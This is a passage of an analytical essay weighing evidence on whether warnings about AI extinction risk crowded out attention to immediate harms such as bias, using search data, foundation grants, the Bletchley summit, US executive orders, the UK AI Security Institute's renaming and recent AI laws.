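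Avoidance therefore remains a conjecture, but researchers could test it by adapting Schubert and colleagues' sterility scenario, in which humanity dies out without anyone being killed. They could describe an AI catastrophe that either kills everyone or leaves everyone unable to have children, then record how long people read and whether they ask for more information. If people avoid the topic because it makes them think of death, they should be more willing to keep reading when nobody is killed.

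## Whether extinction warnings displace immediate harms in policy, news and funding

Most critics who call extinction talk a distraction are worried about what legislators, editors and funders do, which survey experiments on the public can't measure. Evidence from agendas, laws and budgets is messier than experimental evidence, because nobody can randomly assign which governments hear extinction warnings.

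### Why an agenda can be full when worry is not

A frightening briefing can make a minister more concerned about both biased software and loss of control, but if she has only one free hour, she can spend it on only one of them. Few officials understand AI well enough to draft a law on it, so if they spend six months on one bill, the next is delayed. Early choices also have lasting effects, because once a government has written an institute's remit, that remit determines its staffing and spending for years.

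Over a longer period, though, institutions can grow. An alarming subject can lead a government to hold an extra summit or a foundation to open a new programme, and some of that new capacity may go to other problems. So we can't infer displacement from the fact that hours and budgets are limited, and we can't rule it out because spending on immediate harms went up. What matters is a comparison:

$$\text{displacement} = \text{support without the warnings} - \text{support with the warnings}$$

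Suppose funding for work on biased software rises from $10 million to $15 million in the year of the warnings. If the success of ChatGPT would have raised it to $20 million without the warnings, they cost the field $5 million. If it would have reached only $12 million without them, they brought in $3 million. The level funding would have reached without the warnings is always a guess, and much of the disagreement about their effect on institutions comes from different guesses.

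In late 2023, an AI governance analyst tried to check the distraction claim against evidence from new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of people who campaign on immediate harms, foundation grants and the history of environmentalism. The analyst, who sides more with people worried about extinction, called each piece of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt that extinction warnings had displaced attention to immediate harms so far.

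### Searches and news

The search data run from January 2022. Searches for extinction by AI and for biased algorithms might rise together simply because more people had become interested in AI, so the analysis used a causal model that allows for general interest. In its simplest form, such a model looks like this:

$$H_t = a + bX_t + cA_t + e_t$$

Here *H* is interest in an immediate harm, or in a person or group that campaigns on one, during period *t*. *X* is interest in AI's existential risk, *A* is interest in AI generally, and *e* stands for everything else. The key number is *b*, the change in *H* when *X* rises by one standard deviation and *A* stays the same. A negative *b* would suggest that interest in existential risk distracts from immediate harms.

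The analysis covered 14 topics. For ten of them, the 95% interval for *b* included zero. The other four split evenly.

| Search topic | Estimated effect (*b*), in standard deviations | 95% interval | Change in searches after the spring 2023 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
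| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

These effects are fairly small. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations moves a topic from its median level of interest to about the 62nd percentile. The analysis treats copyright as the one possible case of distraction, though its figures also show a smaller negative effect for AI ethics. Critics had expected extinction talk to push copyright, among other subjects, off the agenda. But people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and searches for both copyright and AI ethics rose after the warnings. The negative effects mean only that, according to the model, these searches would have risen further without the warnings.

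The model gives the true effect only if nothing in *e* also drives interest in extinction, which is hard to believe. If a senator questions AI executives about both extinction and copyright, searches for both go up, and the rise in one is mistaken for an effect of the other. The author accepted that the model leaves out influences like this, and their omission is the main reason for calling the evidence weak.

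As a check, the analysis applied the same model to searches for people known for warning about existential risk. It found that interest in the subject raised searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky by only 0.1 standard deviations and slightly lowered searches for Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had called for a halt to AI development in *Time* magazine during that period. A method that barely detects an effect on searches for him could easily miss a modest effect on searches about bias.

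Twitter follower counts are consistent with the positive search results. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained followers suddenly around the time of the warnings or just after. The dispute itself probably caused some of this growth, since reporters covering an extinction warning need someone who disagrees with it. This coverage gives critics a bigger audience, but readers who find Bender through an argument about superintelligence may learn more about that argument than about present harms such as wrongful arrests.

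Neither measure shows what newspapers printed. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, say that English-language media amplified the story of catastrophic risk throughout 2023, but they don't count articles. A direct test would measure how much of all news coverage, and how much of AI coverage, went to bias, surveillance and lost jobs before and after that spring. The two shares could move in opposite directions. If AI coverage tripled while the share of it about bias fell from 20% to 10%, readers would still see 50% more articles about bias.

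### Foundation grants

After the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation increased its annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works. Its support for the League rose from about $114,000 a year ($570,000 over five years, granted in 2021) to about $443,000 a year ($1.33 million over three years, granted in August 2023). Its support for the Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's immediate harms, without saying over how many years.

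These grants make it very unlikely that funding collapsed, at least in 2023. They are weaker evidence against a slower shift, because foundations often take months to approve a grant and longer to change their priorities. The analysis also looked at a few well-known organisations, which are the most likely to keep their funders if money gets tight.

Ford might have raised its grants even without the extinction warnings, perhaps by more, because ChatGPT had made AI a much bigger subject. Or the warnings may have prompted funders to support work on immediate harms. The ten philanthropies made their announcement on the day the British government opened a summit largely about catastrophic risk, which suggests they were paying attention to the summit.

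The comparison with environmentalism is the least useful line of argument, because rich countries mostly brought air pollution under control before they took up climate change, so the order of events was different from that in AI. Air pollution does contribute to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so one could argue that climate change has distracted governments from a more immediate danger.

### The Bletchley summit and the visibility gap

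The critics' best example is the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the first day's programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), delegates discussed risks in four roundtables. One covered misuse, such as biological and cyber attacks, another covered unpredictable leaps in AI's abilities, and a third covered loss of control. The fourth combined election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

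The 2023 analysis counts the first three groups as related to existential risk and accepts the summit as some evidence of crowding out. This count slightly favors the critics. In the chairs' summaries, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the misuse group said that existing models already made cyberattacks slightly easier, which is an immediate harm. The loss-of-control group agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but thought there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. The fourth group borrowed the other side's language, calling AI's societal risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

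The UK government had explained beforehand that, with about 100 participants and two days, it wanted to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. It said that misinformation, bias and mass automation also mattered, but that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with them. According to the 2023 analysis, this was reasonable because a summit suits inherently global risks. An international meeting on the environment will spend more time on climate change than on litter, even if the delegates care about both.

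That defence works only if somebody else is dealing with the other harms. One body the government named was the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that speculation about catastrophe and narrow, technical ideas of safety dominated both that process and Bletchley, leaving a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the risks governments discussed. If they are right, Britain left the problem of bias to a forum that was also neglecting it.

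Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' own evidence is mostly about research. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. Many of the papers dealt with bias, so researchers evidently hadn't stopped studying it. But they didn't analyse policy documents as systematically, or compare policy documents from before and after the warnings. They start from the visibility gap and support it with examples.

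The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union issued at the summit fits their description fairly well. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the countries call fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias critically important, but their joint agenda focuses on risks from the most advanced models. Computer Weekly reported that more than 100 trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it favoured speculative risks over harms already happening.

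Governments probably would not have used those two days to discuss bias if nobody had warned of extinction. The summit was largely a response to fears about advanced AI, and without those fears there would probably have been no summit and therefore no roundtable on bias. The critics have a better case about what came afterwards. A summit establishes which experts governments consult and what officials mean by "safety", and those effects could hurt other causes even if the event itself took nothing from them.

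### The American executive order

Two days before the summit, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI, which the 2023 analysis treats as its strongest evidence against displacement. The order's opening section names fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and harm to workers, along with threats to national security. If extinction warnings had dominated policy in Washington, we would expect the order to neglect immediate harms. Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In the preceding months, members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections, although introducing a bill takes far less of a legislature's time than passing one.

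The order shows that one document can cover both kinds of risk, but not what it would have contained without the extinction warnings. Biden's officials had worked on discrimination by algorithms before 2023, so they would probably have included it in any order on AI. The warnings may have helped the provisions on bias by making the order more urgent, or they may have taken up pages and staff time that would have gone to civil rights.

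Narayanan believes that the first is closer to the truth. When he said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction, he distinguished the claim about individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the claim about the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He wrote that events hadn't supported the claim about coalitions either. Since the 2023 order, he had seen many cases in which the AI safety and AI ethics camps benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together. He didn't list or count those cases, so this is an informed observer's judgment rather than a measurement. It still carries some weight, because Narayanan has long been sceptical of extinction warnings and had made the distraction argument himself.

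Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that campaigns about AI ethics have turned American officials against the word "safety". The fate of the order gives them some support. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That sounds like a rejection of work on fairness, but the president also told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, whichever risk it concerned (Federal Register, 2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in a statement that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page describes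 as "pro-innovation".

But the new administration also wanted fewer restrictions on American companies, and that alone could explain why it removed safety rules. Biden's AI order was item (ggg) in a long list of Biden administration actions that Trump revoked that day. He could easily have revoked it even if nobody had campaigned about biased algorithms, or if nobody had warned of extinction.

This sequence fits poorly with a simple trade-off between the two causes, in which a setback for one should have helped the other. They gained together in October 2023 and lost together in January 2025. That suggests the government's general willingness to regulate AI mattered more than how it divided its attention, although one country with one change of president is too little evidence to settle the question.

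### What the British institute dropped

Britain's AI Safety Institute is a clearer case of an institution giving up work on an immediate harm. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas in which the institute, founded that November, planned to test advanced models: dangerous uses such as weapons and cybercrime, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination and harm to privacy.

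On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same document that its work "won't change", and ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team had always focused on (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 plans, which promised work on bias. Its work could stay the same without a focus on bias if it had never done much of what it promised, but then its original remit overstated how much attention bias would get. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that he was alarmed (*Experts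 ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (ways to check that systems are trustworthy) and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The programme had a total budget of just over £465,000, according to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), and ended in March 2025, the month after his letter. It funded four projects, one of which found racial and gender bias when language models ranked nearly identical CVs. The AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 alone, about 140 times the programme's total, and DSIT (2025), Kyle's former department, plans to give the institute £60 million a year until 2030.

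The ratio is striking, but the Fairness Innovation Challenge isn't all that Britain spends on bias, since the equality and data protection regulators also work on it. Without fears about advanced AI, the institute wouldn't exist, and its £66 million would probably have gone to something other than bias. The more plausible loss is in access to models. The institute tests the most advanced ones, sometimes before their release, which few organisations looking for discrimination can do.

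Concern about extinction does not seem to have been the main reason for the change. Kyle's examples of serious risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and he set up a new team on criminal misuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse images are immediate harms. The announcement also came less than four weeks after Trump had revoked Biden's order, when bias had become a politically awkward subject, and a government that wanted good relations with Washington had an obvious motive to drop it. A critic can reply that the same review dropped bias, a societal risk, but kept loss of control, a speculative one. In his letter, Kyle warns that risks may come "from the models themselves" and says that the country must not ignore them.

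The institute (AISI) still works on some harms to society. It has since listed human influence and societal resilience among its areas of work, alongside cyberattacks and autonomous systems. To explain why it set up a resilience team, AISI points to chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm. The renaming therefore narrowed the list of immediate harms that the institute studies, mainly by removing bias.

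### Recent laws

Laws are a more demanding test than summits or orders, because passing them takes legislative time. In 2024, California's Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, which counts against the idea that extinction warnings had displaced attention to immediate harms. In 2025, within about two weeks, he signed both SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. That same year, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

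Of these laws, only SB 53 needs extinction warnings to explain it. Deepfakes and chatbot suicides have identifiable victims, and parents and victims testified about them. Legislators might have passed more such laws, or passed them earlier, if they had heard less about catastrophe. But only two weeks separated a law on catastrophic risk from one on present harms, which is some reason to doubt that the two subjects compete for the same legislature's attention.

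The European Union's AI Act allows a better comparison, because a draft from before the warnings shows what the law might have looked like without them. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, with strict rules for AI in areas such as hiring, education and policing. Kayser-Bril points out that the Commission didn't mention the collapse of society among AI's risks in its documents that year. He argues that executives began to talk about extinction in 2023 partly because the act, then under negotiation, threatened their profits. If they wanted to replace these rules with different ones, they failed, because the final text of 2024 kept the rules on hiring, education and policing. It also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to take on new duties, such as assessing and reducing large-scale risks. The comparison suggests that lawmakers added the new concern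 to the old one.

Later events fit the distraction hypothesis better. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which were due to apply in August 2026. This would delay protection for people rejected by biased hiring software. The Commission gave practical reasons, including unfinished technical standards and costs to business, and companies would have lobbied against expensive rules even without warnings about extinction.
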